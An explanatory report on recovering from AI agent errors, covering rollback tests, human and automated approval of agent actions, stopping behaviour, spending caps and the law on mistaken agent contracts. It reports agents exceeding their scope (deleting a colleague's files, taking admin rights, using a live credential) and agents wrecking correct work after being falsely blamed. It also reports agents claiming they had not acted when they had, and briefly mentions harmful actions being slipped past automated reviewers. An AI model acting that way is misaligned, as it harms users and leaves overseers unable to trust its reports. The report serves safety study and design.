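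Suppose the connection drops just after the travel agency's agent charges the card. The payment company has taken the $700, but the agent receives only an error message. If it tries again, the traveller pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on faults like this, using simulated services such as payments, databases and messaging.

Each task was run twice under the same conditions. One run was normal, and in the other the action took effect but the confirmation never reached the agent. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the missing confirmation in only 47% of trials. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, duplicating it in 58%.

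The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to a request. A service that receives the same label twice acts only once. In the tests, only three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised such labels. When Sah and colleagues added this feature to all 12, the commercial models recovered in 97% of the trials they could complete normally, and duplicated nothing. Changing the services helped far more than switching models.

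This protection can still fail when an agent repeats a request. Wang and colleagues point out that the model writes each request afresh, so the repeat may differ slightly from the first. If the software computes the label from the request's text, any difference in the text produces a different label. The harness can avoid this by creating one label for each intended payment and storing it outside the agent's context. The label then also survives a restoration, after which the agent may have no record of having paid.

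Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. When the connection failed before the action began, the commercial models recovered in about 78% of trials by retrying, without creating any duplicates in tasks they could normally complete. Retrying never worked when a change stopped halfway through, even with labels. Checking the state first helped in only one of the four tasks tested this way, where the agent could see which part had finished and continue from there. In another, an interrupted Git command left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent had no approved way to remove it.

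### Testing a rollback claim

The travel agency can use the same method to test a supplier's claim that its agent can roll back errors. It should run each task with and without a fault, because an agent that fails both times may be unable to do the task. It should introduce faults before the charge, partway through the booking, and after the charge but before the confirmation. It should also interrupt the refund, which Sah and colleagues did not try.

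The agency should judge the results by the records of the airline, the payment company and the email service. The agent's closing message isn't good evidence, and neither is the final balance alone. If the agent charged the traveller twice and refunded her once, the balance would be the same as after one correct charge.

Other tests can check for failures that users have reported. An employee can edit another customer's booking while the agent is working, then check that the edit survives the rollback. A technician can use the agent's credentials to try to delete the test system's backups and logs. After the restoration, the agency should let the agent run for a while, because it would make a second payment only after it resumes. The agency should also time the whole process, because a two-day rollback would finish too late if the airline allows free cancellation for only one day.

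A few successful rollbacks don't show that rollback is reliable. It takes about 300 successful restorations in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Even 300 trials of one task are weak evidence about other tasks. Sah and colleagues make this point about their own study, which has thousands of trials but only 12 tasks in its main test.

The itinerary email would fail any such test, so the agency has to decide beforehand whether the agent needs someone's approval to send it.

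## When approval steps catch errors

An approval step catches an error only if the reviewer has the evidence, looks at it and refuses approval. If the travel agency requires approval for the itinerary email, an employee will see the email before the traveller does, but that may not prevent the mistake in the failed booking. The email can be polite and list the right flight and hotel even though the hotel hasn't confirmed the room, and the employee can't tell this from a request that shows only the email.

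The reviewer may be a person or a program, and may judge single actions, a whole plan or general rules. The agent can also decide when to stop and ask.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer has to go on | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | One command or message, just before it takes effect | Errors that look routine, and almost anything once the person stops reading |
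| A person approves a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | Later departures from the plan, and problems that appear only during the work |
| A person sets rules in advance | Kinds of action, without any particular case | Harmful actions of a kind that the rules allow |
| A program reviews each action | Often the user's messages and the proposed action | Actions that break a limit the user never stated |
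| The agent stops to ask | Everything in the agent's context | Problems that the agent overlooks, or recognises only after acting |

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

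Programmers' own accounts are better evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

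According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched approval off or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval off. This fits the earlier finding that experienced users auto-approve more. It also means that without automated review, many users would realistically have no review at all.

Users treat plans differently from single requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan covers the whole task in ordinary language, so it is easier to judge than a technical command in the middle of a job. At the travel agency, an employee who read "book the flight, request the hotel, charge the card, send the itinerary" could notice that no step waits for the hotel's confirmation. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of errors caught. A fairer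 test would put the same error in a plan and in a single request, and compare how often people notice it.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of how well people catch dangerous commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the request's text had changed. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, judged the same commands.

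| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either a person or the automated reviewer had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. People did worst on the commands that the reviewer missed, refusing just 5% of them. A more careful person might catch more.

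The testers' refusal rate also fell as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could reflect differences between testers, because those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

People may do better at their own work than they did in this artificial setting. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that they could not do any damage in the study. A programmer responsible for a company's customer records has more reason to read each request. The test also used commands that were recognizably dangerous from their wording alone, so people had no chance to use what they know about their own projects.

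The 89% is also incomplete without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's article doesn't give that rate for this test.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the agent, built the reviewer, and published the test to explain why it was making automated review the default. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of another part of the article, on resistance to attacks. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss just because Anthropic measured it, but the exact figures may not apply to other products or to real work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automated review has since become the default mode on every plan.

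Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

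This comparison avoids the artificial setting but has other problems. Users chose how to work, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the jobs they gave the agent. The percentages also depend on what triggers a flag. For example, if a blocked action makes a flag more likely, the automated group will include more sessions in which nothing bad happened, and that alone will lower its percentage.

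### What automated review misses

Automated reviewers often have less information than the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing the reviewer into a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps hostile instructions in a web page or file from reaching the reviewer.

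A quick check passes most actions, and the reviewer reasons at length only about those the check flags. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

Approval steps work well when an action plainly goes beyond the request. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer caught the mismatch.

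The reviewer did worse in an evaluation published in March 2026 than in the August test, missing 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

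Unclear requests cause far more misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's reviewer with AmPermBench, a set of 128 software maintenance requests with clear goals but unclear limits. Most actions that exceeded those limits went through. Many changes never reached the reviewer because Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project without review.

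*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of three programming agents. The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. Statistical tests found no clear evidence that any of the three reviewers could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

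In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of job tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer allows it. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent was breaking appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Sending the same cases to a more powerful reviewing model did not reliably help, because that model didn't have the rule either.

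When the researchers added a sentence stating the agent's limits, such as that it may delete only the user's own files, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions instead of 67% to 92%, and blocked no more than 3% of permitted ones. When the agents received these limits at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

This is a best case, because the added sentences contained the rules Yang and colleagues used to mark the answers. But it does show that an automated reviewer can't enforce a limit nobody has written down. The user normally knows whose files they meant and can recognise the mistake if they read the request. The August test did not measure this advantage of human review.

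Researchers have also deliberately got harmful actions past automated reviewers.

### Rules that users write in advance

Since stated limits help so much, users could write theirs down once and let the harness apply them every day. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. The agent took 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

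Some participants approved or refused every action. Others decided only on the actions that an AI model passed to them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rule writers and their rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action themselves and 54% for people helped by the AI model. Of these two differences, only the first remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

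Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study can't confirm this.

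The group with the AI model shows how a person can undo the benefit of automated review. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Anthropic's calculation, by contrast, treats a refusal by the automated reviewer as final. A company that combines automated and human review has to decide whether a person may overrule the program, and how easily.

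Some approvals in this study were reasonable. All 31 rule writers who received the request let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is a better test, and 17 of 29 rule writers approved that, compared with 12 of 34 people who reviewed every request. Nobody had real money or files at stake, and a single day is too short to show whether people improve their rules with experience. Rules reduced the number of requests per person from 18 to about 11, but Yan found no reliable time saving after counting the time spent writing rules.

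The people who had to approve every action still refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 requests to review, written in plain language, and more than a third were for actions no one had asked for. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among routine technical ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the results are consistent with people reviewing better when requests are few and easy to read.

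### A limited supply of attention

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that a reviewer's attention is limited and that every unnecessary request uses some of it up. An agent that asks for approval five times a day may therefore be safer than one that asks 500 times, because its reviewer is still reading the requests when a dangerous one arrives.

Turan made this precise with a simulation. An AI model scored 125 actions for risk, and a program sent every action above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer and allowed the rest. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depended on the number of requests already handled, *n*, and on a capacity, *C*:

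chance of catching it = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), once *n* exceeds *C*

The reviewer catches every error until the number of requests exceeds the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the chance of catching an error falls to 60% after 45 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65.

Dangerous actions can get through if the program sends the reviewer too few actions and allows some dangerous ones itself, or if it sends so many that the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which reduced the proportion of dangerous actions let through from 39% to 22%. So many got through even at the best setting because the actions were deliberately hard to judge and the risk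 scores were poor.

Turan says that this result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires, and that no people took part. Anthropic's test offers a rough check. Its testers did get worse as requests accumulated, but they began by catching only about 17% of dangerous commands, whereas the simulated reviewer begins at 100%. If people miss most dangerous commands even when they are fresh, requests will have to be easier to judge as well as fewer.

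Deciding which actions need approval is also hard. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a company can't expect one list of risky actions to suit all its staff.

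### Asking only about irreversible actions

Agents can save reviewers' attention by asking for approval only before irreversible actions and letting people review reversible ones later, for example through staging. For programming agents, this could remove nearly all requests. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, an agent would request approval for eight of every 1,000 calls.

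People's stated preferences partly support this. The Virginia Tech students mainly wanted to approve the email, and 76.6% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But only 23.4% of the practitioners would never let an agent delete files, while 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data, so an approval step that covered deletions but not disclosure would leave out what worries them most.

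The best evidence for approval steps comes from agents that damage their own good work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents 365 tasks in which someone wrongly blames correct work for a later problem. In one, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. No replacement exists, and removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site. The agent has records that support the current setup but can't get the facts needed to tell whether the manager is right. It should leave the certificate in place and ask for more evidence, but some agents removed it.

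With no safeguard, two models running in four harnesses damaged correct work in 41.89% of runs. Damage fell by about 72%, to 11.91% of runs, when the harness blocked any rollback, deletion or similar step until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the step a second time. In these tasks a rollback could itself be the error, so a harness that treated every undo as safe would not have helped.

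Much of the benefit seems to come from demanding evidence, whether or not anyone has to approve the action. A written instruction to present new evidence before reversing finished work, with no gate to enforce it, reduced the share of runs with damage to 13.15%. A gate that closed only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence did slightly better than the others, at 10.82%. Since every accusation in the main tests was false, the results don't show how often these safeguards would delay a reversal that was needed.

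Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which agents had done harmless work, and counted how often different gates would have asked for approval. A simple gate that asked before any change would have made 1,895 requests. Their own gate, which used the five reversibility classes and also watched for possible leaks, would have made 1,904. Both averaged about 1.6 requests per run, so sorting actions by reversibility would not have saved reviewers any attention.

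The agents in these runs did jobs such as banking and customer service, in which many changes affect someone else. Few were private edits that an approval gate could safely ignore. Even when the researchers assumed that the harness saved a copy before adding to a private file, the harmless runs had only one fewer approval request.

In 29 other runs, an attacker got an agent to do something harmful and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their more elaborate gate would have required approval for all 29 actions, and the simple one for 18. The elaborate gate would have covered the other 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have produced far fewer requests, 1,087, but covered only nine of the 29. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused any of these actions.

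Requesting approval only for irreversible actions therefore makes sense for an agent that mostly edits files, but may help little with one that mostly deals with customers. It also wastes reviewers' attention on trivial irreversible actions, such as sending meeting reminders.

A reviewer can also decide after seeing a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a harness that runs the command first and rolls it back if the reviewer refuses, so the reviewer can judge what the command did as well as its wording. This suits changes to files but not the itinerary email, which cannot be rolled back once sent.

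### Agents that stop and ask

An agent could save its reviewers much of this work if it stopped at the right times. It has information that an outside reviewer often lacks, such as the hotel's reply that the room is still pending.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction or two contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair, and one that chooses at random would be expected to pass at most a quarter.

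The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have stopped. Newer models have since appeared, but Liu and colleagues found that models that were good at completing tasks were not necessarily good at stopping, so greater ability alone may not close the gap.

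The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will be more likely to ask questions before consequential steps.

The agent often had the evidence it needed to stop but continued anyway. In 74% of failures on tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, a tool's reply had already contained the warning sign. In 115 runs, about 2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed it had not.

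The order of an agent's steps can determine whether it asks a question in time. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Seven of the models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Asking the customer at that point doesn't restore her original seat. The harness could prevent this by blocking the cancellation until the airline has confirmed the new booking.

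## Limiting and repairing what cannot be undone

When rollback can't undo an error and a reviewer has let it through, a company can still reduce the loss. It can limit in advance how much the agent can do, repair part of the damage afterwards, or arrange compensation for the people harmed.

### Permissions and separate systems

A refund agent that has no access to customers' medical notes can't leak them, whatever mistake it makes. Narrow permissions work even if nobody notices the error, so they are especially useful for preventing disclosure.

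Companies often apply these limits to the wrong thing. PocketOS had separated its test data from its live data but had not separated the credentials, so a token its agent found also worked on the live system. A test system protects the live one only if nothing the agent can find there, including old passwords in forgotten files, gives access to the live system.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that permissions should also cover the people an action affects. Access to a shared calendar, for example, doesn't give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. They also warn that an agent's authority can grow through default settings and remembered permissions. If a shop lets its agent issue larger refunds during the Christmas rush, the extra permission should expire automatically in January.

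Backups need restricted permissions too. The program that makes them can have permission to add copies but not to delete or overwrite them, and the agent needs no access to them at all. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents even the account's owner from deleting a copy before a set date. Locked copies take up storage space, and the lock can conflict with a customer's legal right to have her data erased.

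An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can still issue wrong ones, so the shop also has to limit how many it can issue before someone reviews them.

### Releasing changes gradually

In the earlier example, an agent misread a rule and applied the misreading to 10,000 invoices, with a possible loss of $20,000 on each. If the harness pauses the agent after 100 invoices until the employee has checked its work, the largest possible loss falls from $200 million to $2 million. An error that affects every invoice will appear in any invoice the employee opens.

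Rarer errors can still get through. If the misreading affects one invoice in 200, a batch of 100 has only about a 39% chance of including at least one affected invoice. The pause also has to be long enough for the damage to show. A reviewer can see a wrong total immediately but may not discover a wrong delivery address until a parcel fails to arrive.

### A cap and a one-hour delay

Suppose the refund agent starts sending ten $60 refunds a minute to customers who are owed nothing. An employee notices after 90 minutes and stops it. Assume the shop can't recover money it has sent.

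The shop could have capped refunds at $1,200, or 20 refunds, in any 60 minutes. It could also have held each refund for an hour so that an employee could cancel it. The table shows the loss under each arrangement.

| Safeguard | Refunds that leave before the employee acts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | $54,000 |
| One-hour delay | 300, requested in the first 30 minutes | $18,000 |
| Cap | 40, in two bursts an hour apart | $2,400 |
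| Cap and delay | 20, from the first burst | $1,200 |

The two safeguards work better together if reaching the cap also triggers an alert. The agent would reach the cap after two minutes, and the first refund would not go out for another 58 minutes. An employee who responded within that time could cancel all 20 refunds at no loss to the shop.

An hourly cap is much weaker when nobody is watching. If the fault begins at 6 p.m. on Friday and an employee finds it at 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent can send $1,200 an hour for 62 hours, or about $74,000. The delay barely helps, because it holds back only the last hour's refunds. The shop also needs a limit on the total, say $5,000, after which the agent stops until a person restarts it.

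The payment system has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the agent's context can be lost, as Summer Yue's was when the harness shortened her conversation. The cap should also cover all the shop's agents together, since ten agents with a $1,200 cap each could send $12,000 an hour. The delay has to apply to every interface. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but PocketOS's agent used an interface that did not.

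These safeguards slow refunds down. Every honest customer waits an extra hour, which hardly matters for a card refund that takes several days anyway. The cap matters more on a busy day. If a faulty delivery leads to 50 valid claims at once, the agent can process 20 immediately, 20 an hour later and ten an hour after that. With the one-hour delay, the last customers get their money three hours after asking. An employee could raise the cap for the day, but she would first have to check that the claims are real.

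Some payments can't wait. A travel agency that holds a hotel payment for an hour may lose the room to another buyer. For messages, waiting for a particular event, such as the hotel's confirmation in the failed booking, is often more useful than a fixed delay. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds so that its sender can cancel it. This helps someone who spots a typo, but not an agency whose hotel takes an hour to reply.

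The argument for caps and delays is based on calculations like these and on individual incidents. How much these measures save depends on how soon someone notices a fault, which a company can measure by planting a harmless one and timing the response.

### What people want from a repair

If an error gets past every limit, someone has to decide what to do next. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want an agent to do after it has caused harm. They treat recovery as a choice among routes to a safe state. For instance, after installing malicious software, an agent could disconnect the computer, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and start again. These options differ in speed, thoroughness and the new problems they cause.

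The researchers used a language model to write 775 descriptions of harmful incidents, and then to write recovery plans for them. In a preliminary study, 20 people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers drew eight qualities from these explanations: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, avoidance of side harms, communication, and respect for the user's choices.

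They then recruited 230 people, all in the United States, with degrees and programming skills. Each participant read several incidents, rated two plans per incident on all eight qualities, and chose the plan they would want in that situation. This produced judgments on 1,130 pairs of plans.

People preferred plans that were fast and focused on the main problem. With the other ratings held equal, one extra point for speed on a five-point scale raised the odds that a person chose a plan by about 29%, and one extra point for focus raised them by about 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by about 27%. The other five qualities had no clear overall effect, although some mattered more in particular settings, such as respect for the user's choices in incidents about mental health support.

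Li and colleagues suggest that the more comprehensive plans may have seemed complicated or slow, so we can't conclude that people dislike thorough repairs. The participants were also only imagining harm to themselves, and someone who has really lost customer records may want all of them back. A sensible compromise is to stop the damage quickly and then ask the people affected how much more to repair.

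Individual preferences varied widely. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value, though some of the disagreement may be noise, since each pair required 16 ratings before the final choice. In either case, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a repair that its user would not have chosen.

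### How well agents carried out repairs

To test repairs, Li and colleagues built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu. Each task begins just after an agent has done something harmful. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of sending it to the accounting team. A good repair involves deleting the message, checking who can still open the file, sharing it in the right channel and telling the people concerned. Incomplete repairs are common in such cases because deleting the message doesn't remove access to the file.

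The researchers compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One attempted the repair directly. In the other two, one model proposed ten plans and a second picked one. In one of these, the second model was GPT-4.1, guided by the list of eight qualities. In the other, it was a very small model the researchers had trained on the 1,130 human judgments.

Thirty people watched pairs of videos of the repairs and chose the better repair in each pair. From their choices, Li and colleagues estimate that people would prefer the version with the trained model to the plain agent 67% of the time, and the version with the written list 61% of the time. The advantage was greatest when the agent was limited to 15 steps, presumably because it had less room to correct a poor plan.

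These percentages show how often viewers preferred one agent to the other, not how often the repair succeeded. One agent wins the comparison even if both fail to repair the harm. One viewer noted that both agents had only sent a message asking people to disregard the previous one, and chose the agent that sent it six seconds sooner. The study supports choosing among several plans before starting a repair, but a company can't use it to predict how often the repair will work. Newer models may also need less help with planning.

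The tests also skipped the hardest step, noticing the harm, because every agent learned at the start that harm had occurred. In the public reports of misused files, agents mostly carried on as if nothing had happened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovery depends on reliable detection and that some damage cannot be repaired.

### People who never chose the agent

An agent's error often harms someone other than its user. Suppose the refund agent adds a $60 debt to the wrong customer's account. That customer gave the agent no instructions, can't see its logs and may not know that the shop uses an agent. When she complains, the shop's staff look up her account and find the debt recorded there, so she appears to owe the money.

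Rollback and approval steps don't solve this, because they give control to the shop. She needs to be able to contest the action by having someone with authority reconsider it and correct it if it was wrong. Shi and DiFranzo describe what this requires. She must receive notice of the action and of which organisation is responsible. The notice should include a reference number for the agent's record of the action, so that she doesn't have to reconstruct it herself. The shop must keep the record long enough for her to discover the problem, and the reviewer must be able to change the account.

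The affected customer doesn't need the full log, which may contain other customers' details. A short account of what changed, why, and at whose request would be enough for her to say what is wrong with it. The reviewer needs better evidence than the agent's own summary.

Public descriptions of agents rarely explain how to recover from an agent's action or contest it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents, mostly research papers, and found that 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use and 37 clearly described its logs or monitoring. Only two clearly described a way to recover from an action. One clearly described a way to contest an action, but it came from general research on AI design and did not describe a working agent. Yet 30 of the documents clearly recognised that agents affect people other than their users.

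These counts don't show how many companies lack a complaints procedure. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did most of the coding, and a company may handle disputes through a support office that its technical documents don't mention. But a support office can resolve a dispute only if it can find the agent's action, and few of the documents explain how it could do that.

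European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Cancelling a loan would probably qualify. Wrongly recording a $60 debt might not, although the customer could still demand that the shop correct inaccurate data about her.

### Contracts that an agent makes by mistake

Correcting an account costs the shop little. But when money or goods have already changed hands, somebody has to bear the loss, and who bears it often depends on whether the agent's action binds its owner.

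In the United States, the main statute on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model text that becomes law when a state adopts it. Every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's binding version of Section 10, which deals with errors. Suppose a customer mistakenly orders ten lamps instead of one from a shop's automated system. She can cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't take this right away in its terms of sale, but it can avoid the problem by showing her the order and asking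 her to confirm it.

This rule protects people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program, but it doesn't cover a mistake by the program itself. If the customer's own AI agent orders the ten lamps, Section 10 helps her only if she and the shop had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, her side followed it, and the shop would have caught the error had it followed the procedure too. Otherwise, she has to rely on the general law of mistake or the shop's returns policy. Businesses that trade through agents could use this provision by agreeing that each side will repeat the quantity and price back before an order takes effect.

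The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has written newer rules with AI in mind. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting treats an automated system as a tool. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an action by the system counts as the action of the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, so a company can't escape a contract simply by blaming its agent.

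An optional article softens this by preventing the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a travel agency's agent offers $30,000 for a $300 hotel room, the hotel should realise something is wrong, but if it offers $330, the agency will probably have to pay. The rules for cancelling share trades similarly cover absurd prices but not plausible errors.

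The model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024, but UNCITRAL's (2026) table of enactments, issued on 1 September, has no column for it. The model law also does not settle whether the travel agency can recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent, which depends on their contract and on other law.

### Duties to supervise

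The European Union's AI Act addresses errors by regulating how companies design and supervise AI systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, including by disregarding, overriding or reversing its output and by stopping it in a safe state. The article has no rule on who compensates a person harmed before anyone intervened.

It also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These probably include a personnel agent that can dismiss employees, like the one in Microsoft's example, because the Act's list includes decisions about ending employment. They probably don't include an ordinary refund agent.

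These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

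In 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises companies to set limits on what an agent can access before they deploy it and to make particular people accountable for it. The framework is voluntary, so a customer can't base a claim on it alone, but it could help her if a business promised in a contract to follow it.

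### Card rules and insurance

Card networks set their own rules, which bind banks and merchants by contract. In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa each announced a system for purchases by AI agents. The agent receives a token in place of the card number, and the network can link that token to the agent and to limits the cardholder has set. If the agent spends $500 when the limit is $100, the record should make the overspending easy to prove.

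A bad purchase within the limits is harder to dispute. Cardholders can usually challenge a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as described, but neither ground applies when an agent buys the wrong size of shoe from an honest shop. Also, under US law on debit cards and electronic transfers, if an account holder gives someone her card or password, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. The rule was written for people, and how it applies to AI agents is unsettled.

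A business can also insure itself, but its existing policy may not cover an agent's errors. Since January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk has offered American insurers standard clauses they can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. The clauses are optional, so a business would need to check its own policy to see whether it includes them.

Specialised cover is also available, such as a policy for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected, which the start-up Armilla introduced in 2025 and which is underwritten at Lloyd's of London. Such cover depends on an initial measurement of the system's performance. If an agent handled 95% of requests correctly when the insurer assessed it and later handles 85%, the business may have a claim. But a costly mistake may not count as underperformance if the agent still handles 95% correctly. Small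 losses will often fall below the excess, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. With an excess of $10,000, the shop in the payment example would bear its whole $1,200 loss.

Insurers have reason to be cautious, since thousands of businesses may use the same model. A faulty update could lead to claims from many of them in the same week, whereas fires and burglaries mostly happen independently.

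| Rule or contract | Is it binding? | Whom it helps after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10 of the US Act | Yes, in states that have adopted it | Mainly a person who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's program |
| UNCITRAL's model law | Only where a country enacts it | With the optional article, a user whose agent made an obvious mistake |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | People supervising the system, who must be able to stop it |
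| Singapore's framework | No | Nobody directly |
| Card network rules | Yes, by contract, for banks and merchants | A cardholder with a recognised ground for dispute |
| Insurance | Yes, by contract, for the insurer and policyholder | The policyholder, subject to exclusions and the excess |

### When compensation can support trust

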